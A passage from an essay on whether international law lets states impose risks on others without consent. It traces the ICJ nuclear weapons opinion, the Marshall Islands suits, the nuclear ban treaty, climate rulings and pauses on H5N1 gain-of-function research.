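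Twenty-eight states sent written statements to the International Court of Justice for *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), and twenty-two spoke at the hearings. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki appeared with the Japanese delegation. The United States, Britain, France and several of their allies urged the Court to decline the request. The United States called the question vague and abstract, and warned that an answer could undermine progress on disarmament. The judges rejected these objections by thirteen votes to one.

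Two of the arguments for illegality concern countries outside a war. The Pacific island state of Nauru relied on the law of neutrality, which traditionally forbids warring states from sending troops into neutral territory. Nauru argued that the law applies equally to cross-border damage from a weapon used elsewhere. If so, a state may not use a weapon whose fallout will land on a neutral country, however good its reasons for fighting. Other governments cited the 1972 Stockholm and 1992 Rio declarations, which oblige states to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. Their opponents answered that these rules were meant for peacetime and did not mention nuclear war.

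The judges accepted much of what the objectors said about the danger. They wrote that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time" and could destroy all civilization. They confirmed that states have a general duty to respect other states' environments, and said the environment means the health and living space of people, including those not yet born. They also held that neutrality applies in every international war, whatever weapons the two sides use.

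But they drew only modest conclusions. In their view, the environmental treaties were not meant to take away a state's right of self-defence, so a state need only consider environmental damage when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate. On neutrality, they said only that the principle applies, "whatever its content". They reported the view that it rules out weapons whose effects nobody can confine to the countries at war, but did not decide whether that view was right. This is a serious gap because it left Nauru's question unanswered.

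Britain argued that some nuclear attacks would harm few civilians, such as a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area. The judges were not persuaded, observing that no state defending such limited uses had specified when they would be justified or shown that they would not escalate into all-out nuclear war.

### What fifty years of deterrence proved

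No treaty banned nuclear weapons everywhere, so the judges turned to customary law. A practice becomes customary law when states follow it consistently because they believe the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call opinio juris. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so states were consistently following some practice, but it was difficult to say what that practice was.

Governments that considered nuclear weapons illegal argued that fifty years without nuclear war reflected a belief among states that using them was forbidden. The nuclear states and their supporters replied that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence, and that the circumstances had fortunately never arisen. The absence of nuclear war is consistent with both explanations. The International Court of Justice found states "profoundly divided" on the matter and concluded that it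 could not identify an opinio juris (a shared belief among states that the law requires something) against nuclear weapons. It also said that it did not intend to pronounce on the policy of deterrence.

The objectors also had General Assembly resolutions as evidence. In 1961 the Assembly had declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter, and it had passed similar resolutions many times since. The judges agreed that a series of resolutions can show a legal belief, or opinio juris, taking shape. But the 1961 resolution had passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and several later ones had also met substantial opposition, so the judges decided that the resolutions did not establish such a belief. They wrote that the tension between a "nascent" opinio juris and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was hindering the emergence of a rule against using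 the weapons.

In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that neither treaties nor custom specifically authorize the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that neither comprehensively prohibits it. The practice of deterrence helped to explain why no prohibition had developed, but the judges did not find that decades of deterrence had made nuclear war lawful. The opinion therefore does not show that long practice creates a right to endanger others.

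Even this limited effect gives a lot of power to the states that create the danger. They can stop a customary ban from forming by continuing to practise deterrence, even though most of the world votes against them every year. Schwebel was comfortable with that. He conceded that the non-nuclear states had protested too vehemently for their acquiescence to establish the legality of nuclear threats. But he thought a rule against such threats could not arise either, because five major powers practised deterrence with the support of their allies. Together these states had most of the world's military and economic power and a very large share of its population.

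Another judge, Shi Jiuyong, voted for all the Court's conclusions but objected to this part of the reasoning. In a statement attached to the opinion, the *Declaration of Judge Shi*, he called deterrence a policy of certain states, which the law should regulate. He argued that letting the policy shape the law would make the law "accord with the needs of the policy of deterrence". He also rejected the suggestion that the states supporting deterrence counted for more because they were powerful. They were a minority among more than 185 states, and all states are equal in international law.

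Shi's argument is stronger if the question is whether those exposed to the risk have agreed to it. Military and economic power is not evidence of consent. Population is more relevant, but many of the people Schwebel counted live in countries that expect nuclear weapons to protect them, and they cannot agree on behalf of people elsewhere. Counting governments oddly gives Nauru as much weight as India, but it at least includes the objections of countries that are in danger and have no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed protector.

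Schwebel also found something like tacit consent in Latin America. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco made the region a nuclear-free zone, and the five nuclear states later promised not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against its members. Several attached reservations. Britain, for instance, said it might reconsider if a member committed aggression with a nuclear state's support. No member objected, and Schwebel inferred that the members recognized nuclear use as lawful in some circumstances. But they were receiving a new promise and may not have wanted to dispute its exceptions. The British exception also applied to a member that had joined in an attack, and a government can leave that unchallenged without agreeing that fallout may kill its citizens when it has attacked nobody.

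### Seven votes to seven

The ordinary laws of war still applied, and the nuclear states accepted that they cover nuclear weapons. These laws forbid attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. The judges thought that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with them. They also held that threatening force is illegal if using it would be, so deterrence could be lawful only if some use of nuclear weapons would be. Moral philosophers dispute whether it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, but no government at the hearings contested the legal rule about threats.

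The judges split seven to seven on that point, and the president of the Court, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to carry the finding. The Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the laws of war, but it could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with the survival of a state at stake.

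The seven opponents disagreed with one another, so the vote was not a simple split between judges who supported nuclear weapons and judges who opposed them. Three of the seven, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma, had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive prohibition. But Schwebel thought that fifty years of practice supported the legality of nuclear threats in certain circumstances.

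The judges said they did not know whether a state may use nuclear weapons to save itself. This open case matters most to defenders of deterrence, who usually present the weapons as a last resort. It is less clear whether it covers a nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally that has no such weapons. In their reasoning the judges wrote of a state whose own survival is at stake, but the text they voted on mentions only the survival of "a State", which could be the ally.

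The judges based this uncertainty partly on every state's fundamental right to survive, which neutral countries also have. If a nuclear exchange could cause worldwide famine, protecting one state's survival may endanger the survival of others that have no part in the conflict, but the judges did not compare these interests in their opinion.

The last finding was unanimous, and the fourteen judges included nationals of all five nuclear-weapon states. They held that states must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those talks. On this reading, Article VI requires states to achieve disarmament, not just negotiate about it. That undercuts the idea that the NPT records a permanent acceptance of five arsenals, because the arsenals that non-nuclear members tolerated were supposed to be temporary. The General Assembly responded by calling for negotiations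 to begin in 1997 on a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, and it has passed a similar resolution every year since.

### The Marshall Islands sue

The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958, while administering the islands for the United Nations. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed nine applications at the ICJ, one against each nuclear-armed state, seeking a judgment that, unlike an advisory opinion, would be binding. It alleged that the nine states had failed to negotiate disarmament, and that Britain, for example, was improving its weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely.

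Six of the Marshall Islands' nine cases never began, because the ICJ can hear a case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction. Of the nine nuclear states, only Britain, India and Pakistan had made general declarations accepting it. The Marshall Islands invited China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States to accept it for this case, and none did. The court therefore cannot judge a nuclear state's conduct without that state's consent, even though the state can put people in danger without theirs.

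The other three cases failed in October 2016 because the judges found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. For there to be a dispute, the judges said, the evidence must show that the accused state was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the other state opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied on several pieces of evidence against Britain:

- In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged all nuclear states to intensify their efforts towards disarmament. The judges said this encouraged them to do more and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.
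- In February 2014 it had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The judges replied that Britain had not attended, and that the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong.
- In December 2013 it had voted for a General Assembly resolution demanding urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, while Britain had voted against. The judges warned that a vote on a resolution with many parts does not show a state's position on each part.

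Filing the lawsuit could not create the missing dispute, because a state would then have no chance to respond before being sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* gives the votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases as nine to seven.

The International Court of Justice's ruling in the Marshall Islands' case against Britain was about timing and notice. Requiring notice before a lawsuit has some merit, but it is hard to believe that British officials did not know that many non-nuclear states thought Britain was neglecting Article VI. A dissenting opinion found that a dispute was already emerging before the application. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, wrote that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The judges did not find that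 Britain had complied with Article VI or that the Marshall Islands had accepted the danger. They acknowledged that its people's suffering gave it special reasons for concern.

A letter to the British government setting out the complaint might have fixed the defect, but Britain had raised four other objections that the judges did not rule on. It argued, among other things, that the other nuclear states, whose interests were at stake, were absent from the case and that a judgment would have no practical effect.

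### The ban of 2017

Non-nuclear states had meanwhile begun to write a treaty without waiting for nuclear states. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, which rules out deterrence as well as nuclear war. It came into force in 2021, and by November 2026 it had 75 members and 26 further signatories.

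None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). They and nearly all their allies boycotted the negotiations. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they did not intend ever to join. They said the treaty ignored the realities of international security and was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. They argued that the ban would not eliminate a single weapon, because it did not address the threats that made deterrence necessary, and that it could divide states that should work together through the NPT.

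The three governments also denied that the treaty reflected customary law or contributed to its development. This was a sensible precaution given the 1996 opinion, in which the judges had found an emerging legal belief against nuclear weapons. The 122 votes for a ban might look like evidence that this belief was growing, and states that said nothing might appear to agree. Nuclear states know that silence can count as acceptance, and they objected when they faced a rule that might bind them.

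The objection about security may help to justify deterrence, but it is irrelevant to whether the rest of the world has agreed to it. A policy can benefit a state that never consented to it, just as an operation can be good for a patient who refuses it.

The treaty's members held its first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist speaking for IPPNW (2026), told them that a war using a fraction of today's weapons could bring famine to billions of people. In Finland, she said, more than 95 percent of the population would lack adequate nutrition within two years. The members adopted a declaration by consensus. According to the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), it challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and says that these create unacceptable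 risks. It also calls nuclear weapons a threat to the security of every state, presumably including those that own them.

The members of the nuclear ban treaty, which reject the risk, agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They put off a decision on creating a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported, so long-term help still has no settled funding. The states that tested most of the weapons remain outside the treaty.

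### Choosing an umbrella

Many non-nuclear governments want nuclear weapons to protect them. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia all rely on American promises of defence, and Schwebel thought it obvious that states in such alliances accept the legality of using the weapons in some circumstances. Finland joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden, which voted for the ban in 2017 but never signed it, joined in 2024. The disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), describes a debate in Japan about relaxing the country's long-standing principles so that American nuclear weapons could enter. He treats it as part of the growing reliance on the weapons that alarmed the Review Conference.

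Joining a nuclear alliance is the strongest evidence that some non-nuclear states have accepted the risk. A government that joins does so expressly, usually after public debate, and knows that its territory may become a target. Finland understood this when it joined NATO. But it accepted the protection of its allies' nuclear weapons because it feared Russia, which also has them. It did not agree to Russia's arsenal, and it might well have preferred a world in which neither side had nuclear weapons.

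An ally can accept the risk only for itself. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons imposes no duties on the United States or Russia, neither of which has joined. For the same reason, an agreement between Finland and the United States on how to defend Finland cannot waive Nauru's objections.

States outside the alliances have not all taken the same position either. Many fewer states have joined the ban treaty than the 122 that voted for it, and Rahman could say that a majority of the world's countries supported it only by including those that had signed but not ratified. Some of the rest may be indifferent, or reluctant to annoy a powerful partner. Their failure to join is poor evidence that they accept the risk, but it is not a refusal. Paraguay's position is clearer. It belongs to the NPT, the Latin American nuclear-free zone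 and the ban treaty, so the farmer's government has promised never to have nuclear weapons and has called on all other states to give theirs up. It could do little more to withhold consent, yet the farmer faces the same danger as if it had agreed.

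## Does the law treat greenhouse emissions as permitted or as wrongful?

Greenhouse emissions seem the strongest candidate for a precedent that people may endanger others without asking them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but every state emits greenhouse gases, and almost everyone contributes by driving, cooking or heating a home. The gases trap heat, which raises sea levels and worsens heatwaves, floods and droughts, often for people who did little to cause it. Burning coal, oil and gas was lawful for two centuries, and governments licensed the mines and subsidized the fuel.

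This long history is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most of it hardly anyone knew of the danger, and people cannot accept a risk they have never heard of. As late as 1979, the First World Climate Conference called it only "plausible" that carbon dioxide would gradually warm the atmosphere. The UN General Assembly first recognized climate change as a common concern of mankind in 1988. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, cites an estimate that 58 percent of all emissions up to 2019 came before 1990, and the other 42 percent came in the three decades that followed. By then governments knew about the danger, and some of the countries most exposed to it had objected in writing.

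### What the islands put on record

In 1992 governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty underlying later climate agreements. Small island states wanted it to protect their claims for damage but did not succeed, as Nauru (2024) recounted in a letter to the ICJ. In June 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, proposed a clause to preserve the existing rules on liability. A similar clause was still in a draft that August, but negotiators left it out of the final text.

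Several island states then made the point themselves in declarations they attached when joining the convention. The UNFCCC's *Declarations Status of Ratification of the Convention* lists these statements. Nauru declared that its signature "shall in no way constitute a renunciation of any rights" under the law of state responsibility, which requires a state that breaks an international obligation to stop the breach and repair the damage. Fiji and Kiribati used almost the same words on signing, as did Papua New Guinea on ratifying. A larger group, including Vanuatu, the Marshall Islands and the Philippines, made similar declarations when joining the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each member sets its own target for emissions.

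As Nauru acknowledged, these declarations could not change what the treaties required of anyone else. Without them, though, an emitting state might have argued that the islands, by joining a treaty with no liability clause, had settled for whatever it offered. Judge Schwebel had drawn a similar conclusion from the silence of Latin American states about the nuclear powers' reservations. If silence counts as agreement, other states should be taken to have agreed to the islands' declarations, since none objected.

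Governments worried about paying compensation also protected their position, through a clause in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement. It specifies that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. These governments and those that might claim compensation all joined the treaty, and both groups put on record that they had conceded nothing by doing so.

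Nauru also tried to use the reasoning about nuclear weapons. In 1996 the practice of a few nuclear states and their allies had helped to prevent a customary ban. Nauru's lawyers argued that no customary rule can form without the states it specially affects, and that any rule about emissions specially affects the states that suffer most from climate change. On this view, islands could stop the climate treaties from becoming a general rule that excuses emitters. However, even if this argument succeeded, the islands would still have to show that emitters had broken some other rule.

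### Three lawsuits

While the islands were reserving their rights, others sued governments and companies. *State of the Netherlands v. Urgenda Foundation*, a case note, reports that the Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, sued the Netherlands on behalf of itself and 886 citizens. It wanted the country to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had given a range of 25 to 40 percent for developed countries in a scenario for limiting warming to about 2°C. The Dutch government had planned a 30 percent cut but later lowered its goal to the European Union's target of 20 percent.

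The government replied that the IPCC's range was not binding and that a court order would interfere with parliament's work. A district court rejected these defences in 2015 and ordered the 25 percent cut, according to the judgment of the Hoge Raad (2019), the Dutch supreme court. The district court held that the small Dutch share of world emissions did not reduce the duty of care, and noted that the government had never argued that a larger cut would be too burdensome. An appeal court upheld the order, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The supreme court let the order stand in December 2019, also on the basis of the Convention, as EJIL: Talk!'s *A New Classic in Climate Change Litigation* (2020) reported. According to the case note *The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet*, each country is responsible for its own share and cannot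 avoid that responsibility by pointing to the rest of the world.

Urgenda won its case against the Dutch government, but the order still allowed the Netherlands to emit up to three-quarters as much as in 1990. The judges found the government's plan inadequate without forbidding Dutch people to burn gas.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in April 2024 in a case against Switzerland. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, and four individual women argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women and that their government was doing too little to limit warming. By sixteen votes to one, the judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by missing an earlier emissions target and failing to set a proper national limit on its remaining emissions. They rejected the argument that a small country's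 emissions are too small to matter. But they held that the four women were not affected severely enough to bring the claim themselves, so only the association could. The judgment gives people a right to an adequate climate policy, which is much weaker than a right to refuse the risk.

The third claimant, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, is a farmer who lives in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake that is growing as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which had produced about 0.38 percent of all emissions since the Industrial Revolution. He asked RWE to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his home from a flood, or roughly €17,000.

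A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. As Ashurst, a law firm, explains, the judges reasoned that the danger of a flood would remain without RWE's emissions, and that nobody could separate one company's gases from everyone else's. The appeal court in Hamm disagreed and heard evidence. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* describes its ruling of 28 May 2025, which rejected most of RWE's defences:

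- RWE said its share was too small to matter. The judges compared it with the shares of other emitters, among which RWE ranked 42nd in one study, and found it substantial.
- RWE said it could not have foreseen the damage. The judges held that a company of its size could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal contributes to melting glaciers.
- RWE said its power stations were lawful and had official permits, so Lliuya had to tolerate the effects. The judges replied that what matters is the harm to his property, and that a permit does not as a rule oblige third parties to put up with harm.

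The third answer directly addresses the argument from two centuries of legality. A permit records an arrangement between a company and its own government. Lliuya was not a party to that arrangement and had no vote in Germany, so it is hard to see how the permit could show that he agreed to anything.

He still lost, because the judges considered the risk too low to count as an imminent threat. Court-appointed experts had put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at 1 percent, or about one in 3,000 a year. He argued that this figure should be multiplied by two to four because warming is making the mountains less stable. The judges rejected that argument and added that even the higher figure would be under 5 percent. This is the kind of threshold Smith criticized, and it has the fault he described. If a thousand families each lived below a lake like this, they would all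 lose in court, although about ten could expect a flood within thirty years.

The claim failed on the evidence, so the judges did not need to decide whether emitters can be liable. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) stresses that their remarks on liability do not bind other courts. Still, after a decade of litigation, the judges carefully considered and rejected the view that lawful emissions cannot wrong anyone.

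### The question from Vanuatu

Two months later the ICJ gave its own answer. Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling, Defying US and Petrostates* traces the case to 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu, who began lobbying Pacific governments in 2019. Vanuatu adopted their idea, and 132 states sponsored the request for an advisory opinion, which the General Assembly made without a vote in March 2023. Ninety-six states and eleven international organizations took part in the proceedings, more than in any earlier advisory case.

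The Assembly asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, for other states and for present and future generations. It also asked what legal consequences states face if they have caused significant harm to the climate through what they did or failed to do. The Court answered on 23 July 2025, and all fourteen judges voted for every conclusion, unlike in the nuclear case.

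The judges first decided what conduct the questions covered, and they took a broad view. They included the production of fossil fuels as well as their consumption, and the licences and subsidies governments give producers. Kuwait (2024), a major oil exporter, had argued that nothing in the climate treaties requires states to stop producing, using or exporting fossil fuels. At the hearings, the United States opposed creating new legal obligations, as Global Issues' *States Individually Accountable For Contributions to Climate Change* (2024) reported.

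The judges next had to decide whether the climate treaties displaced all other rules. Some states regarded the treaties as a carefully balanced bargain that did. On that view, a state that kept to the treaties would have no further duties, and the islands would have given up their other claims by joining. Nauru answered in its written comments that a special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or if states clearly intended it to. The judges agreed, found neither a conflict nor such an intention, and concluded that the ordinary law of state responsibility still applied. They cited as support the islands' declarations, which the first islands had attached to their signatures as a precaution more than thirty years earlier.

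### A duty to take care

The most important of the general rules requires a state to prevent activities on its territory from doing significant harm to the environment elsewhere. Arbitrators first recognized this duty in a dispute between the United States and Canada over fumes from a smelter, which they decided in 1941. In 2025 the ICJ concluded that the duty applies to greenhouse emissions and binds every state that burns fossil fuel. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm across a border, and not a process to which the whole world contributes. The court relied partly on a passage about respecting the environment of other states in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, although in that case the passage had not been enough to settle Nauru's complaint about fallout.

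The duty applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if nobody has yet been hurt. Judges assess the risk by looking at its probability and severity together, and the greater they are, the more care a state must take. A state does not break the law merely because harm occurs, however. It must act with due diligence, which means taking the measures that others can reasonably expect of it. Because scientists have established the danger of climate change beyond dispute, the judges called the standard "stringent". Among other things, a state must:

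- adopt rules designed to bring about deep, rapid and lasting cuts in emissions, and enforce them;
- keep up with the science, and not use remaining uncertainty as a reason for delay;
- assess the effects on the climate of particularly significant new projects;
- in some cases, notify other states of a risk and consult them in good faith.

The last requirement is the closest the Court came to saying that states must ask before they endanger others. A state that must consult its neighbours has to take their objections seriously, but it does not need their agreement. If Nauru objected to a new coalfield in Australia, for example, a duty to consult would entitle it to a hearing and might lead to changes in the plan, but Nauru could not veto the coalfield.

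Rich countries must take more care than poor ones because the standard depends on a state's means. The judges considered what each state can do and how much it has emitted, but did not rule on whether emissions for basic needs should count differently from emissions for luxuries. Members of the Paris Agreement may choose their own targets, but each target must represent the member's highest possible ambition and be stricter than the one before, and all the targets together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. States that leave the agreement are still bound by the general duty. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, points out that this duty continues to bind the United States after its withdrawal.

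Companies and households burn most of the fuel, and some governments argued that states are not responsible for those emissions. The judges replied that a government is responsible for its own failure to regulate, and may have broken international law if it does not take the measures needed to limit private emissions. Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. This duty does not make the companies liable. A state may have acted illegally by issuing a lax licence even if the oil company that complied with it did not.

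### "Everyone does it"

When they considered legal consequences, the judges dealt most directly with the argument from common practice, that it may seem arbitrary to hold any one state responsible when all states emit and the gases mix in the air. They accepted that the danger comes from the sum of all emissions over time, and that a particular activity may be insignificant on its own. But they held that states must take the combined effect into account when deciding what to allow. Because states have contributed to very different degrees, and scientists can estimate each state's current and past emissions, an injured state may make a claim against one wrongdoer without suing all the others.

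The Court treated the fact that everyone emits as a complication in dividing up responsibility, not as an excuse. The judges also did not suggest that islanders had accepted rising seas by running their own diesel generators.

The other defence was that nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular government. The judges answered that a state can break its duty whether or not anyone can prove that it caused damage, in the same way that a drunk driver breaks the law even if he gets home without hitting anybody. Other states can demand that it stop. Proof of causation becomes necessary only when a victim asks for reparation, and here some governments said that causation was impossible to prove, while others wanted the Court to presume it. The judges rejected both positions. A state seeking reparation would have to show four things:

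1. Another state breached an obligation, for example by failing to regulate its emitters.
2. The state making the claim suffered damage.
3. Climate change contributed to the event that did the damage, which scientists can often establish.
4. There is "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage.

The causal link will be the hardest of these to prove. The ICJ conceded that it is weaker than in cases of local pollution, and left future courts to assess it case by case. The damage also has to result from the breach, not just from the state's emissions in general. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide when due diligence would have kept it to 80 million. Presumably it would owe reparation only for the harm done by the extra 20 million tonnes, and a court would first have to decide that 80 million was the right figure. The court would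 also have to decide when the duty began, which the ICJ left open. A start date of 1990 would exclude more than half of all emissions up to 2019.

A state that won its claim could receive money, help with rebuilding or restoring ecosystems, or an apology. If the exact damage can't be calculated, a court may award a lump sum in exceptional cases. But the judges declined to consider compensation for harm caused by lawful conduct, and they found that the principle that polluters should pay applies between states only if a treaty provides for it. An island state would therefore receive nothing for damage from emissions that were consistent with due diligence.

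The judges in Hamm thought a company might have to pay for harm from lawful emissions, which is close to Nozick's idea that people may impose some risks if they compensate the victims. Under the ICJ's opinion, however, a state owes compensation only if it has failed to take enough care, so the victims of careful emitters are owed none.

The judges held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, an obligation lawyers call *erga omnes* ("towards all"). Landlocked Paraguay could therefore demand that another state end a breach without showing any damage to itself, although it could not claim reparation for itself. It might still have no court in which to bring the case, as the Marshall Islands found with most of the nuclear states.

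### After the opinion

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. SDG News' *Climate Governance Is Expanding* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Yemen and Liberia. The 1961 resolution against nuclear weapons met much stronger opposition, so the climate vote is better evidence that most governments, including many in high-emitting countries, believe they have legal duties.

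To win that support, the sponsors toned down the text under pressure from major emitters, according to Newswav's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing*. The resolution repeats that a state in breach may have to stop, give guarantees and make reparation, as Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) notes, and it asks the UN secretary-general for a report in 2027. But the campaign group Climate Rights International complained in *UN* (2026), its statement on the day of the vote, that the follow-up excludes any assessment of whether particular states have complied.

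Courts have cautiously moved in the same direction. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by environmental groups and young Norwegians about licences to explore for Arctic oil. It found no violation, but said a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil, as well as from extracting it, before approving such a project. In Switzerland, four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari are suing the cement company Holcim using the same approach as Lliuya, and in December 2025 a court in the canton of Zug agreed to hear their claim. Columbia Law School puts Holcim's share of emissions at 0.42 percent.

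The ICJ's opinion is advisory and does not order anyone to do anything. Foster notes that 2024 was the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and that governments plan to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as a 1.5°C limit would allow. The judges did not let the emitters' practice decide the law in this case. In their view, states may not emit as they please, although someone who looked only at what states do would still conclude that they may.

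The Court emphasized that the wrongful act is a state's breach of its obligations, not the emission of greenhouse gases as such, so its opinion does not ban emissions. A state that did everything due diligence required would still emit some gases for years, and these would add slightly to the danger facing Nauru. Nauru would have no legal complaint under the Court's reasoning, even though it never agreed to this added danger.

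## How have scientists and governments restrained research that could start a pandemic?

Several times since 2012, scientists and the US government have halted experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, for example by helping them spread, because a laboratory accident could endanger the whole world. Nobody has conclusively shown that such experiments ever caused an outbreak. They are the disputed kind of gain-of-function research, which gives biological agents new or stronger properties. Much of that research is harmless. Nuclear states, by contrast, did not need anyone's permission to build their arsenals, and coal companies needed permits only from their own governments.

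### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people who handle poultry. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimated death rate of about 60 percent among known patients, compared with about 1.1 percent for COVID-19 in the United States. But H5N1 rarely passed between people, so outbreaks stayed small.

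In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could travel through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often study because their airways resemble ours. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. The results suggested that H5N1 might evolve in nature to spread among people, and they also suggested which kinds of mutation to watch for.

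Other scientists feared that the new virus would escape, or that somebody would use the published results to make it deliberately. A virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people, but nobody could safely test whether this one would. In December 2011 the US government, advised by a board of biosecurity experts, asked the journals Science and Nature to publish only the main conclusions, as Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported. The teams had already made the virus by then, so the government was deciding only who could read about the experiments.

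### A moratorium by the researchers themselves

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, promised a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, so that others could discuss the risks. The 39 signatories worked on influenza in several countries. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, found only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, a moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering from 1974 to 1976.

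Researchers extended their pause on H5N1 transmission research to a year while governments reviewed safety rules and reached different conclusions. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, noted that Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced form of the second-highest laboratory containment level adequate. Canada required the highest level for H5N1 viruses that spread efficiently among people. A pandemic that began in a Rotterdam laboratory would still have reached Canada, so the stricter Canadian rule protected Canadians only against accidents in Canadian laboratories.

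In January 2013 the researchers declared the moratorium over. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier and García-Sastre acknowledged the risks but argued that "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks" because a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature.

The danger of a natural pandemic is not enough to justify the research, because the experiments add a second danger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic in a given year, and the research would reduce the harm from such a pandemic by 1 percent. The expected benefit then equals the expected harm from a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally bad pandemic. If the chance that the research starts one that year is higher than that, its expected harm exceeds its benefit.

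The moratorium's one advantage over all later restrictions was that it applied to the signatories wherever they worked and whoever funded them. But the researchers who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published new rules on H5N1 and other pathogens on 21 February 2013, a few weeks after the moratorium ended.

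### Pausing the money

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Its reasons included the ferret studies and a series of accidents at government laboratories, though the accidents were unrelated to gain-of-function research. The NIH institute for infectious diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects it believed the pause covered.

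The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals. Agencies that wanted to fund research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen had to refer the proposal to an HHS panel, which would compare the risks and benefits. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control experts, called the framework's principles reasonable but thought the government could strengthen the review.

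In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted only four referrals to the panel up to July 2025. Researchers changed three of the projects to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. The review therefore restrained the projects that reached it, but the NIH decided which projects to refer.

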